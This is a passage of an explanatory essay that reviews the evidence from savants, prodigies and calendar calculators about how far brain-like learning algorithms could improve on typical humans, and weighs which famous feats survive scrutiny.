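# What exceptional human minds show about how far brain-like learning algorithms could be improved

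## Why look to exceptional people for evidence about learning algorithms?

A small number of people have mental abilities far outside the usual range. Some can recite whole books, others can name the weekday of any date, and others remember what they did on almost any day of their adult lives. A few children play an instrument or do mathematics like an adult professional. Psychologists have long studied such people to learn about memory, autism and talent. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have become interested in them as possible evidence of how much better a learning machine could be than a typical human brain.

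All human brains share one basic design. They grow from nearly the same genome and have the same regions and kinds of cells. Yet some people can do things that most people cannot. If their brains differ only slightly from typical ones, then a slight change to the design has produced a large gain. Engineers who built an artificial learner on the same principles could make that change too, and others that no human brain has ever had. "Headroom" here means how far a learning system could improve on typical human performance while keeping the same basic design.

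*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024) argues that small changes in the quantities that govern how a brain learns can greatly raise intelligence, and that near Einstein's level a slight edge lets a person solve some research problems much faster. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* (2025) argues from examples such as Stephen Wiltshire, who drew New York after a twenty-minute helicopter flight; the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who has played ten opponents at once while blindfolded; and Trevor Rainbolt, who can identify a country from a photograph he sees for a tenth of a second. The essay suggests that if human brains can do this much, a more intelligent machine should surprise people further.

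One reader of that essay objected that Rainbolt himself credits his skill largely to deliberate practice, and that dozens of people are better than he is at the geography game that made him famous. Another noted that any strong chess player has to hold positions in mind to read ahead, so playing blindfolded is less of a leap than it looks. Neither objection shows that the feats are ordinary, but a feat that seems to require an unusual brain can be mostly the result of long practice.

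Most of the evidence comes from three groups of people. A savant is a person with a developmental condition or brain injury who has a skill far above their general level. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, describes a musician with an intellectual disability who played his first concert at seven and now travels to perform at fundraisers. His part in making a pumpkin pie, by contrast, is to crack the eggs. Specialists call a savant "prodigious" only if the skill would be exceptional in anyone. People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM, or hyperthymesia) can recall what happened on almost any date of their lives. A prodigy is a child who reaches an adult professional level in a demanding field, usually by about age ten.

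### Learning algorithms and their settings

A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a system in response to experience so that it performs better later. For example, each time a user marks a message as junk, a spam filter gives a little more weight to the words in that message. The rule for adjusting the weights is the learning algorithm, and the weights are what the filter has learned. The same distinction applies to people. Memory athletes, who compete in memorising, use techniques such as the "memory palace", in which they imagine the items they want to remember at points along a familiar route. An athlete who masters this technique has learned something very useful, but may well have done so with an ordinary learning algorithm.

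A setting is a quantity that controls learning but isn't changed by it. Engineers call it a hyperparameter, to distinguish it from the parameters that learning adjusts, such as the strengths of connections in a network. Learning rate is how much a single experience changes the learner. A child who fears all dogs after one bite has a high learning rate for dogs. Network size is the number of units and connections, and a larger network can distinguish two similar faces that a smaller one would confuse. Memory decay is how fast memories fade, which determines whether someone remembers a phone number heard once for ten seconds or ten years.

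Steven Byrnes (2021), in *The Intense World Theory of Autism*, gives an example of the choices that a learning algorithm's settings determine. A person who has seen A, then B, then C ten times in a row will expect C the next time A and B appear. Should two repetitions have been enough? And what should a learner expect after 72 repetitions followed by two occasions when C did not appear?

A textbook learning rule, much simpler than anything in the brain, illustrates the question. Let *p* be the learner's estimate of the chance that C will follow, starting at zero. After each trial, the rule replaces *p* with *p* + α(*x* − *p*), where *x* is 1 if C appeared and 0 if it did not. The learning rate, α, is the fixed fraction of the gap between *p* and *x* that each trial closes.

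| Learning rate (α) | Estimate after 2 repetitions | After 10 repetitions | After 72 repetitions, then 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 65% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 75% | over 99% | 25% |

The learner with the higher rate looks much better at first, because it has almost mastered the pattern while the other is still learning it. If the two failures that follow are flukes, the slow learner is right to keep its estimate and the fast one has discarded 72 trials' worth of evidence, but if the world has changed, the fast learner is right.

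Byrnes concludes that no setting is correct for every environment. The best choice depends on how regular the patterns are, how long they stay stable, and whether a false alarm does more harm than a miss. The system can learn under a very wide range of settings, but some favour memory for detail, some favour generalisation (good performance on new cases), and others save energy or guard against overconfidence in unfamiliar situations. The learning rate is only one of many such settings. Brains must also somehow set how similar two situations have to be before a person reasons from one to the other, and how much of the network to devote to each signal from the eye.

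If one combination of mental traits is best for leaving descendants in a particular biological niche, it need not be the best one for proving theorems. This is part of why it is attractive to infer from exceptional people that better machines are possible. However, a person with a spectacular memory may be worse at something else as a result.

Byrnes estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume exists for learning within a lifetime. This part of the brain learns by changing the connections between neurons. Here, a brain-like learning algorithm means an artificial learner that works on the same principles. It need not imitate neurons in every detail, and a program is not brain-like just because it contains a neural network.

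An engineer can choose a program's settings directly, but a brain's settings come from genes and development, and partly from chemistry that varies by the minute. Byrnes thinks that acetylcholine and serotonin, two of the brain's signalling chemicals, link these settings to a person's level of arousal. In his view, this is one way autistic people might come to learn differently. If ordinary sights and sounds keep someone highly aroused, their settings will shift too.

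The other route Byrnes proposes is a physical difference in the neurons. Henry and Kamila Markram and their team studied rats exposed before birth to valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that raises the risk of autism in human children. The rats had 50% more direct connections between neurons within a local circuit, and their wider networks rewired faster after a night of stimulation. Byrnes suspects that a brain with proportionally more local connections would pick up more specific features and fewer links across the senses or between subjects. The same person could then have both savant-like memory and real deficits.

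This is a conjecture, and Byrnes, who says he is no expert on autism, labels much of the essay as speculative. It draws on the "intense world" theory, which holds that autistic brains respond too strongly to the world. Remington and Frith (2014), in *Intense world theory raises intense worries*, observed that this theory had itself received plenty of press but very little academic scrutiny. The more basic claim, that brains have settings and that people differ in them, does not depend on the theory. It would be odd if every human brain learned at exactly the same rate. It is still uncertain whether such differences are large enough, and of the right kind, to produce a savant.

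### Three explanations of exceptional ability

The motivation explanation is that exceptional people differ mainly in what they want to attend to and practise. Someone who prefers thinking about calendars to anything else, and does it for years, will become extremely good with calendars without any unusual learning machinery, and may stay poor at the things they neglected. Control over one's own attention could also matter a great deal. The essay *llm catapult*, on Gwern's website, notes that children can choose what to learn about by exploring and asking questions, and that in theory a learner with this freedom needs far fewer examples. If motivation is the whole story, ordinary people who practise the same skill for as long and with as much appetite should reach the same level, which neither rival view gives any reason to expect.

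According to the settings explanation, exceptional people's brains learn with unusual settings, such as a high learning rate or slow memory decay. The best test uses material that the person has never practised and does not care about. A savant with either setting should retain more of it from the first exposure, but should also show a related weakness, such as trouble letting go of a pattern that no longer holds. Neither extra practice nor general talent would produce that combination, since general talent should help without causing a specific weakness.

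The genetic-tail explanation is that these people are the expected extremes of ordinary variation. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread in a population. If a trait follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, about one person in six is more than 1 SD above the mean, about one in 740 is more than 3 SD above, and about one in a billion is more than 6 SD above. A trait such as height is polygenic, meaning that very many genetic variants influence it, each with a small effect. Polygenic traits tend to follow a bell curve for the same reason that the totals of many coin tosses do. If 10,000 variants each add or subtract a point with even odds, the average person has 5,000 helpful ones and the SD is 100 points. Someone 6 SD above the mean has 5,300 helpful ones. Such a person is one in a billion, even though each variant they carry is found in half the population.

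If the genetic-tail explanation is right, exceptional people should be about as common as the curve implies, with their numbers falling smoothly towards the top. To test this, one could work out how many SDs above the mean a savant's skill lies and whether the human population is large enough to contain such a person by chance. A cluster of people far beyond the point where the curve predicts anyone would count against the explanation, whereas rare mutations or injuries that shift a setting could easily produce one. Some skills are hard to put on a scale, however. Anyone can take a vocabulary test, but most people's attempts to draw a city from memory would be too poor to score, so it is hard to say how many SDs above the mean someone who can do it is.

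These explanations can be true together, partly because motivation concerns what a person does with their time, settings concern how the brain changes as a result, and the genetic tail concerns where the difference came from and how rare it should be. If thousands of common genetic variants together raised a person's learning rate, that person would have unusual settings and also be at the end of an ordinary distribution. A child who remembers train timetables without effort may come to enjoy them more and so spend longer on them. Unusual settings can also have causes other than inherited variation, such as a drug that reaches the brain before birth or an injury that damages it afterwards. A person with complex mental machinery that other people lack altogether would be much harder to explain, since evolutionary theory gives strong reasons to doubt that such machinery can arise in one individual.

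Different savant skills may also have different explanations. Motivation seems to be a good explanation for calendar calculation. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a given date moves forward by one weekday each year, or by two when a leap day falls in between. With a few more rules of this kind and a lot of practice, a person can work out the weekday of any date. The method is not especially hard, but very few people want to spend their time practicing it. Much the same may be true of factoring large numbers in one's head.

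Memory savants are harder to explain by motivation. Kim Peek reputedly memorised thousands of books almost word for word, and it seems that an ordinary person could not match this by rereading each page more often. Ordinary people who excel at memorising rely on elaborate techniques, so unusual settings are a natural explanation for at least part of Peek's ability. A sceptic can reply that savants have spent extraordinary amounts of time on their special skill, and are weak at other things because they never practise them. If the settings explanation is right, the settings that produce the gift also cause the weakness, which should persist however much the person practises.

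## Which extraordinary feats are well documented?

Kim Peek's memory is one of the main reasons to think that some brains learn with unusual settings, so it matters how much of it researchers have measured. The same goes for other famous feats. In a controlled test, investigators choose material the person has not seen, score the answers against a record, and give other people the same task. A filmed demonstration is weaker evidence, because the performer may have prepared and often nobody scores the result. An anecdote depends on the memory and honesty of whoever tells it, and people retell successes more often than failures.

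### Kim Peek

The best-known account of Peek is *Inside the Mind of a Savant*, a Scientific American article by Darold Treffert, a psychiatrist who specialised in savants, and Daniel Christensen, who first scanned Peek's brain in 1988. It reports that Peek began memorising books at 18 months, as people read them to him, and knew 9,000 by heart at 54. He read a page in eight to ten seconds. According to the article, he also knew every area code and zip code in the United States, could give directions within any major American city, and could identify hundreds of classical compositions and say when and where each was first performed.

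Peek had severe disabilities too. He walked with a sidelong gait, could not button his clothes, and could not explain many common proverbs. When his father asked him to lower his voice in a restaurant, he slid down in his chair. His brain had a malformed cerebellum, which may account for his poor coordination, and abnormalities in the left hemisphere. It had no corpus callosum, the main bridge between the brain's two halves. Treffert and Christensen speculated that the halves might therefore have worked in some ways as one giant hemisphere. But some people without a corpus callosum have no detectable problems, and Treffert and Christensen said nobody could yet link the scans to any of Peek's skills.

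Peek scored an overall IQ of 87 in psychological testing in 1988. Some of his subtest scores were in the superior range and others in the range of intellectual disability, so the report concluded that the overall figure was not a valid description of his ability.

None of this measures his memory for books, and the profile reports no controlled test of it. An examiner could easily have run a good one by picking 50 passages at random from the 9,000 books, reading out the first line of each, and comparing Peek's continuation with the printed page. If Peek had got all 50 right, the examiner could have been 95% confident that he knew at least 94% of the passages in the collection. Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist, spent many years testing the mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky, but there seems to be no comparable record for Peek.

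The evidence for Peek's abilities is a collection of stories. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reports that he read *The Hunt for Red October* in just over an hour. Four months later, when someone asked him the name of the book's Russian radio operator, he quoted the whole relevant passage. According to Charuchandra's *Savant in the Limelight, 1988–2009*, Treffert first encountered Peek in a phone call in the 1980s. Peek asked for Treffert's date of birth and then listed historical events from that day and that week, which convinced Treffert that Peek was a savant.

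These stories are fairly good evidence of an exceptional memory. Peek didn't choose Treffert's birth date, and the very large audiences he and his father later appeared before could ask him anything. But quoting one passage from one novel doesn't show that he knew 9,000 books word for word. *Where do Savant Skills Come From?*, by the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman in Scientific American, puts the number at roughly 12,000, and neither article explains how the books were counted. Either total is at least possible, since reading 12,000 books at an hour each would take less than five hours a week for 50 years.

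Kaufman also repeats the claim that Peek could read two facing pages at once, one with each eye, but cites no test of it. Peek's missing corpus callosum doesn't make the claim much more plausible. Each eye sends signals to both halves of the brain, so the absence would not by itself let each eye read independently. Someone could have tested the claim by showing him two unfamiliar pages for eight seconds and then asking about both.

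### The twins and the matches

In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife For a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks described autistic twins with a seemingly supernatural sense of number. When a box of matches spilled from their table onto the floor, both twins immediately cried "111". Most people can take in only about four objects at a glance, so this would be an astonishing feat of perception. But the matches belonged to the twins, and according to the LitCharts study guide to the book, critics have suggested that they may have counted them beforehand. Dropping a different number of matches would have settled the question. George Johnson points out in *Oliver Sacks and the Amazing Twins* (2013) that Sacks ran no further tests and published the story almost 20 years later, when the twins had lost their powers.

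Sacks also wrote that the twins amused themselves by exchanging six-digit prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Only about one in 13 six-digit numbers is prime, so a long run of them would be hard to produce by luck. Sacks said he joined in, using a book of primes to offer an eight-digit prime and later a ten-digit one. He said the twins eventually reached 20-digit numbers, which he had no way to check.

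In a letter to a journal of autism research, Yamaguchi (2006) questioned Sacks's description of the book of primes. There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion and 455,052,511 below ten billion. Even at 5,000 to a page, the smaller list would fill more than 10,000 pages. A book might have held a selection of ten-digit primes, but when Yamaguchi asked, Sacks conceded that his may have gone only up to eight digits. Sacks had since lost the book, along with his other sources. Yamaguchi still thought the report basically true but advised readers not to take its details literally.

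Sacks's private papers give more reason for caution. The neurologist Pria Anand discusses the journalist Rachel Aviv's reporting on them in Nautilus' *The Confabulations of Oliver Sacks*. In a letter to his brother, Sacks called the book a collection of "fairy tales". In one chapter, a grieving patient recovers and joins a theatre group, but Sacks's journals suggest that she never joined one. Anand's article does not discuss the twins, but a feat that rests entirely on Sacks's word now has very little support.

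Laboratory tests have confirmed a more modest skill with primes. *Memory characteristics in individuals with savant skills*, by Linda Pring, describes an autistic man called Michael (not the twin) who could recognise four- and five-digit primes in about 11 seconds. Checking a five-digit number by division takes at most 65 smaller primes, because any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Doing 65 divisions in 11 seconds would be fast, but someone practised at mental arithmetic can take shortcuts. The skill Sacks described is much harder, because checking a 20-digit number by the same method could require dividing by all 455 million primes below ten billion, which would take more than 14 years at one division a second.

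### Stephen Wiltshire's cities

Stephen Wiltshire's ability to draw cities from memory is well documented, since he does it in public and on film. The accuracy of his drawings is less clear. In 2008 he spent five days drawing a 13-foot panorama of London after a short helicopter trip along the Thames. The Mail's *Genius' extraordinary panorama of London* compared the drawing with photographs of the same views. Wiltshire had drawn a building at Canary Wharf much too low, moved a tower block away from the Gherkin skyscraper, shifted the Post Office Tower, and enlarged St Paul's Cathedral.

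The article treats these changes as artistic choices, and they may well be, but nobody can tell a deliberate change from a failure of memory by looking at the picture. It praises him for getting the number of floors right but doesn't count how many buildings he got right or wrong. London was also a poor test of what he can learn from a single flight, because he had lived there since childhood and his sketchbook was full of its office blocks. A stricter test would use a city he had never seen, with no photographs to study afterwards, and would give an experienced architectural artist the same flight and five days to draw.

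Laboratory evidence suggests that savant artists do not have camera-like memories. Pring's review gives no memory scores for Wiltshire, but it describes a 1987 experiment by O'Connor and Hermelin that compared savant artists with people of similar IQ who had no gift for drawing. The savants were no better at recognising shapes they had seen. They did better only when they had to draw their answer, for example by reproducing a complex figure from memory. Another exceptional draughtsman, known as EC, showed the same pattern.

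Hermelin and Pring found something similar with perspective in 1998. They asked nine savant artists and nine gifted children to draw cars or planes at different distances along a road or runway. Both groups correctly made the distant ones smaller. They then had to choose models of the right size and place them along a road or runway marked out with bricks. The gifted children could still apply the rule that distant objects look smaller, but the savants could not.

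Much of the savants' advantage seems to come from knowing how to draw. Someone who has drawn thousands of office blocks can remember a façade as one window design and the number of floors and columns, then fill in several hundred windows without having memorized each one. Wiltshire's drawings are still exceptional. The experiments used simple shapes rather than skylines, and a group result may not apply to the group's most gifted member. But the drawings alone don't show that he stores an image of the whole city.

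### Musical savants

The best evidence comes from music, where an experimenter can play a savant an unfamiliar piece and compare the savant's performance with the score note by note. In 1985, Sloboda, Hermelin and O'Connor reported a study like this of a man they called NP, who lived in a residential home for autistic people, and Kaufman describes it in detail. NP's verbal IQ was 62, and he could repeat only five digits forwards and four backwards. Yet he could learn a new sonata-length piece in three or four hearings.

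The researchers played two unfamiliar piano pieces to NP and to a professional pianist of about his age and experience, and asked both to play back as much of each piece as they could. One piece was tonal, meaning that its melody and chords followed the conventions of most Western music, with one note serving as home. The other used whole-tone scales, in which all the steps are equal and no note sounds like home. It had fewer notes and an equally simple rhythm, so a listener who merely recorded sounds should have found it easier.

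NP played the tonal piece almost perfectly after about 12 minutes and no more than four hearings. He could still play it 24 hours later, though more mechanically. The professional played only the first eight bars well, and none of the other professionals tested did even half as well as NP. On the whole-tone piece, the professional could play the first 12 bars without a mistake by the third attempt, while NP was still making errors. NP became visibly distressed and refused to go on.

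NP's mistakes also tended to preserve the structure of the music. This suggests he was rebuilding each piece from a thorough knowledge of how tonal music works, much as a fluent speaker can repeat a long sentence but not the same words in random order. If his brain had a high learning rate for every kind of sound, he should have coped better with the whole-tone piece. The study may overstate how unusual NP was, because many classical pianists learn mainly from written scores, whereas he had listened obsessively to music on the radio from an early age. Musicians who learn by ear might have come closer to matching him.

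In a later experiment, Ockelford and Pring made a more suitable comparison, between DP and SE. DP is a blind man with autism and severe learning difficulties who knows thousands of piano pieces from memory and performs internationally. SE is a jazz musician and music student. Both have absolute pitch, the ability to identify a note without hearing a reference note first. About one person in 10,000 in the West has it, but according to Pring, every musical savant in the published literature does.

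The two men each heard 120 chords of four to nine notes and tried to play each one back after a single hearing. DP reproduced nearly 97% of the notes correctly and usually began within a second. By comparison, someone pressing nine keys at random within the range used would hit, on average, fewer than three notes of a nine-note chord. SE did very well but not as well as DP. The researchers never found DP's limit, because the number of fingers he had restricted how large the chords could be.

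Some comparisons show a less clear gap. Pring, Woolf and Tadic compared musical savants with musicians and non-musicians in two experiments. In the second, the savants made no errors, but their advantage over the musicians was not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to low statistical power.

### Photographic memory

A person with a photographic memory, in the popular sense, could look at a page and read it from a mental image years later. BBC Science Focus' *Experts no longer believe in photographic memory. Here's what convinced them* reports that there is no official record of anyone who can do this. The nearest thing psychologists have confirmed is eidetic imagery, which Searleman's *Is there such a thing as a photographic memory?* describes. An examiner shows someone a picture on an easel for 30 seconds, then takes it away. An "eidetiker" says they can still see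 the picture and describes it in the present tense, scanning it as though it were still there.

Estimates of how many children have eidetic imagery range from 2% to 10%, but almost no adults seem to have it. The images usually last from half a minute to several minutes, and a deliberate blink can permanently destroy one. Eidetikers often alter details and sometimes invent things that were never in the picture, so their images are not as accurate as photographs.

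The main exception is "Elizabeth", a 23-year-old artist who taught at Harvard. Charles Stromeyer and Joseph Psotka announced in 1970 that she could look at a page of poetry in a foreign language and then recite it forwards or backwards, according to a report at the time, The Harvard Crimson's *Photographic Memories Do Exist*. Their main experiment used random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of patterns that each look like noise. When a person views one pattern with each eye, the brain combines them and a hidden shape stands out in depth. Elizabeth viewed the first pattern with one eye and later had to combine her memory of it with the second pattern, which she viewed with the other eye.

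The design was clever because neither pattern alone reveals the shape, and it is hard to see how a verbal trick could help. Each pattern had 10,000 black or white dots, so memorising every dot in one would be like memorising about 3,000 random digits. She may not have needed every dot, since people can often see the hidden shape even when some dots are wrong.

Nobody has repeated the result. Elizabeth later married Stromeyer and declined to take the tests again, according to Discover's *Is a Photographic Memory Real?*. In 1979 the researcher John Merritt tried to find someone else like her by printing a similar test in newspapers and magazines. Merritt estimated that about a million people tried it, according to RIOT IQ's *What Is Eidetic Memory?* (2026), and 30 sent in the right answer. He visited 15 of them, and none could do it while a scientist watched.

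If everyone with the ability replied, and the 15 people Merritt did not visit lack it too, then fewer than about three people in a million have it. That would still allow for as many as 24,000 among the world's eight billion people, so the search does not prove that Elizabeth's result was fraudulent or mistaken. But because the search found no one else, the case for photographic memory in adults rests on one woman, whom only one team tested.

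### How common are savants?

The most widely quoted figure is that about one autistic person in ten has a savant skill. It comes from Bernard Rimland, who found special skills in 9.8% of autistic people in 1978. Rimland relied on parents' reports, and parents may overrate a child's one strength. The definition of a savant is also loose enough to include people with "splinter skills" such as memorising licence plates. Only about half of savants are autistic, so the figure does not give a rate for the whole population.

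Prodigious savants are far rarer. Kaufman says specialists have documented fewer than 100. If 1% of the world's eight billion people are autistic and Rimland's rate is right, there are about eight million autistic savants, or more than 80,000 for every prodigious savant on record. Part of that gap must come from how people find such cases. A savant enters the literature when a family, a doctor or a journalist notices the skill and a researcher has time to write about it. Someone with the same ability in a remote village, or in an institution with no piano, would probably never appear there.

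Repetition distorts the numbers further. Scientific American Mind's *Islands of Genius* (2003) mentions about 100 cases of savant syndrome in the scientific literature. In the Mail's article on Wiltshire, this kind of count of published cases has become a claim that he is one of only 100 savants "diagnosed throughout the world", although Treffert alone met around 300 people with such abilities.

This uncertainty makes the genetic-tail explanation hard to test. If 100 prodigious savants are alive, they are one in 80 million people, which on a bell curve corresponds to a cutoff about 5.6 SD above the mean. If there are 10,000, the cutoff is about 4.7 SD. Nobody has run a survey that could distinguish between the two estimates.

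### Which feats survive scrutiny?

| Feat | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying unfamiliar tonal music after a few hearings | Controlled test of NP against professional pianists | Survives |
| Reproducing chords of up to nine notes after one hearing | Controlled test of DP against another musician with absolute pitch | Survives |
| Recognising five-digit primes; naming the weekday of a date | Timed laboratory tests | Survives |
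| Drawing a city from memory | Public demonstrations; laboratory tests of other savant artists | Survives as a drawing skill, but not as exact recall |
| Peek's recall of books and facts | Public demonstrations and anecdotes | Exceptional memory very likely; thousands of books word for word unproven |
| Peek's reading of two pages at once | Anecdote | Unproven |
| Seeing 111 matches at a glance; exchanging 20-digit primes | Sacks's account alone | Does not survive |
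| Photographic memory in adults | One experiment that nobody has repeated | Does not survive |

Most of the well-documented feats involve highly structured material in a field the person has spent years absorbing. Kim Peek might have been an exception, since he memorized phone books as well as Shakespeare, but he died in 2009, so nobody can test him now.

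## Can ordinary people reach the same level by practice?

Calendar calculation is a good test of the motivation explanation because, unlike drawing London from memory, it can be done by following a few written steps. An ordinary person can learn the steps, practise them, and compare their speed with a savant's.

### Finding the weekday of a date

There are only 14 possible calendars, because a year can begin on any of the seven weekdays and either is or isn't a leap year. Those two facts determine the weekday of every date in the year.

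The calendars also repeat in a fixed order. Over 28 years, a given date moves forward by 28 weekdays, plus seven more for the leap days, for a total of exactly five weeks, so 1998 had the same calendar as 1970. Century years such as 1900 and 2100 interrupt this cycle because they aren't leap years, but a longer cycle of 400 years has no exceptions. It contains 97 leap days, so a date moves forward by 400 + 97 = 497 days, or exactly 71 weeks.

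These sums use arithmetic modulo 7, which means dropping all the whole weeks and keeping the remainder. The mathematician John Conway turned this into a quick mental method. It relies on the fact that several easily remembered dates always share a weekday within a year, including 4 April, 6 June, 8 August, 10 October, 12 December, 9 May and 5 September. Conway called that weekday the year's "doomsday". To find the weekday of 18 September 1990:

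1. Start from the anchor for the 1900s, which is Wednesday, the doomsday of 1900.
2. Divide 90 by 12. This gives seven dozens with six years left over, and those six years include one leap day. Add 7 + 6 + 1 to get 14. (Each dozen counts as one because twelve years and their three leap days move a date by 15 days, or two weeks and a day.) Since 14 days is exactly two weeks, the doomsday of 1990 is also a Wednesday.
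3. 5 September is therefore a Wednesday, and so is 19 September. The 18th is a Tuesday.

Someone with a method like this can compete with savants. Budge's *It will happen on the 32nd of the month* describes tests that the psychologists Richard Cowan and Neil O'Connor gave to six savants and to JC, a Princeton mathematics professor who is almost certainly Conway. On twentieth-century dates, JC was faster than all but one of the savants. On dates from 2079 to 2099 he beat all six, and on a test that went up to the year 820,000 he equalled the best of them.

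Minati and Sigala (2013), in *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, studied YV, an outgoing 30-year-old with no sign of autism who can name the weekdays of up to 93 dates in a minute, or about one every two-thirds of a second. His method takes an average of four additions and three divisions per date, but for familiar years he relies on shortcuts and memorised dates. For remote years he first converts the date to a more familiar one, for example by replacing 2238 with 1838. In a brain scanner, he judged whether dates fell on a Monday and was right 97% of the time for years near the present but only 77% for the most remote ones.

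Minati and Sigala think other people could acquire this skill. YV and Conway show that a person can calculate at a savant's speed without being autistic, but neither man is typical. YV has postgraduate training in mathematics and computer science and scored 157 on a reasoning test with an average of about 98, and Conway was a famous mathematician.

Students are closer to ordinary people. Bernard Rimland described a graduate student, Benjamin Langdon, who tried to match the speed of a calendar savant. Langdon practised for a long time without success, then suddenly found that he could do it without consciously going through the steps. This is only an anecdote about one student, but training in mental multiplication is better documented. According to Minati and Sigala, James Staszewski trained two undergraduates for at least 175 hours over three years, and they became dramatically faster at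 solving problems. They had become better at remembering intermediate results and had discovered more efficient strategies.

### How savants do it

Most calendar savants can't explain their method, and many are too weak at arithmetic to be using a formula like Conway's. In *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, Kennedy and Squire looked for clues to the method in two savants' answers. DG, who was nine when testing began and had an IQ of 52, answered 1,399 questions about dates from 1993 to 1998. He got 82% right and took 4.6 seconds on average. RN, a man in his thirties with an IQ of 104, answered 1,730 questions about dates from 1971 to 1999. He got 78% right and took 5.5 seconds on average.

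DG did best on the first of the month, but he did not become steadily slower or less accurate as the dates moved through the following week. He should have if he had memorised the first day of each month and counted forward. Neither savant seemed to know about the 28-year cycle, and their knowledge covered little more than their own lifetimes and the next few years. Kennedy and Squire concluded that both had probably memorised the 14 calendars, although RN's memory was patchy. He scored 58% for dates in May, June and July and 85% for the rest of the year.

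DG was still learning during the study. For a year he did badly on dates in 1993, then he improved from 37% to 96% between two sessions less than three weeks apart. By his mid-teens he knew every year from 1985 to 2007 well. His father then reported that DG had lost interest in calendars and started memorising highway maps and the weather in various cities. The motivation explanation would predict this, since he learned while he studied calendars and moved on when something else interested him more.

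DG looked at a single month from an unfamiliar year, such as May 2063, for one second, and then answered questions about other months of that year with 94% accuracy. Someone who already knows the 14 calendars needs only the weekday on which the month begins and whether it is a leap year to identify the right calendar. The feat therefore does not require an extraordinary visual memory, although Kennedy and Squire suggest that DG has a good visual memory of the calendar. RN could not do the task well even with up to 30 seconds per page, so the two savants had evidently organised their knowledge differently.

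Kennedy and Squire also asked DG to learn short lists. He did better than three boys his age on dates and times of day, but worse on numbers and three-word sentences. If his brain had a high learning rate for everything, he should have done well on all four. RN did better than his own three controls on every list, although his lead on sentences was not clear-cut, so a generally good memory may be part of the explanation in his case.

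The same pattern appears in a larger group. Heavey (1997) found that calendar savants remembered more calendar items than people matched for age, verbal IQ and diagnosis, but did no better on other material. In *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge* (2012), Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues asked eight savants to memorise lists of eight dates without working out the weekdays. The savants recalled an average of 5.9 dates when all fell on the same weekday, but only 3.9 when the weekdays varied, even though the lists did not show the weekdays. In another experiment, seven of the savants recalled an average of 6.3 out of eight dates when they were 28 years apart, and about four when they were 11 or 17 years apart. A list of Easter Sundays gave no such advantage, because the date of Easter depends on the moon.

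These savants had learned how the calendar is organised, which made dates easier for them to remember. The musical savant NP remembered conventional tonal music far better than whole-tone music, and chess experts have a similar advantage with positions from real games. In each case the good memory could result from expertise, so it is not good evidence of unusual settings. The experiments also don't show how the savants acquired that expertise. Heavey and colleagues had no comparison group, because people without the skill found the lists too hard to remember.

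Other savants combine memory with calculation. Thioux, Klaiman and Schultz (2008), in *Memory, Rule, And Arithmetic In Calendar Calculation*, proposed that calendar calculation can rest on many memorised dates, some knowledge of the calendar's rules, and simple arithmetic. Thioux and colleagues had developed this model to explain Donny, a savant who covers the years 1 to 9999 and can answer in less than a second. Someone who knows the 14 possible yearly calendars and the cycles in which they repeat would not need to study 9,999 printed calendars, which no one could have done.

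*Two Day-Date Processing Methods in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator* (De Marco, Iavarone and Santoro, 2015) describes FB, a young Italian man who used both memory and calculation. He made six errors in 492 dates. He took an average of 3.3 seconds for past dates, however long ago they were, and 23.7 seconds for future ones, with the longest delays for the most distant years. He explained that every four years he had to move five days forward, which is correct. When two future dates were linked by a calendar rule, he answered the first in 14.2 seconds and the second in 5.3. The same rules didn't help him with past dates, which he apparently just remembered. He also knew the dates of 19 out of 21 past Easters but none of the 21 future ones.

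Sven Bölte, an autism researcher, tells Europa Star's *The Mysteries of Time* that some savants answer too quickly to be calculating. This is probably true, but YV is about as fast as Donny, so speed alone can't distinguish a savant from a practised expert. Bölte was on a team led by Dubischar-Krivec that compared very small groups of autistic and non-autistic calendar calculators in 2009. According to Europa Star, studies have found the neurodivergent calculators faster and more accurate, though slower on remote dates. Comparing people who had spent the same number of hours on calendars would be more informative.

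### A neural network that learned dates

Some researchers think study and interest don't fully explain these skills. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* argues that savants implicitly grasp the laws behind calendars after seeing a limited number of them, without using an explicit algorithm. This would be impressive generalisation, because the learner has to combine the day, month and year. Knowing only that a date is the 18th, only that it is in September, or only that it is in 1990 gives no clue to the weekday.

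In 1990 the psychologist Dennis Norris tried to train a neural network on examples to name the day of the week for any date. Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma describe the experiment in *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*. The network learned the dates it had seen but could not generalise to new ones. Norris then divided the problem into three simpler steps and trained a separate network on each. This version got more than 90% of new dates right, and most of its errors were in January and February of leap years. Norris concluded that the network had succeeded only because a human had broken up the task for it.

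Weijters and colleagues showed that this help was unnecessary. They trained networks on a random fifth of the dates between 1950 and 1999, with no intermediate steps, and tested them on other dates from the same period. A standard network got 28.8% of the new dates wrong, compared with about 86% for guessing. Adding "weight decay", which steadily shrinks the network's connections unless the examples keep strengthening them, brought performance close to that of Norris's three-stage system. A third version, also trained to represent dates with the same weekday in similar ways, did better still.

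In this case, the learner improved because of its settings rather than better teaching. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the two more successful networks also had 25 units in their middle layer and the standard one had 12. But none of the networks needed to be given arithmetic or rules, so a child could in principle learn the calendar's structure just by looking at a lot of dates.

However, the networks needed up to 2,000 passes through 3,653 dates, or about seven million presentations. At five seconds per date, that would take a person around 10,000 hours. A child who learned the same skill from a few calendars would be generalising far more efficiently than these networks, but ordinary children also do that when they learn to talk. Evidence for the settings explanation would have to show that savants learn faster than other people from the same calendars.

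### Teaching people who had never tried

Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018) made a comparison of this kind in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*. They first considered two explanations for why savants might practise so much. Happé and Vital proposed that people who pay little attention to what others are thinking have more time and mental effort to spare for their own interests. If so, autistic savants should have weaker social skills than other autistic people. Simner and colleagues suggested instead that savants rehearse obsessively.

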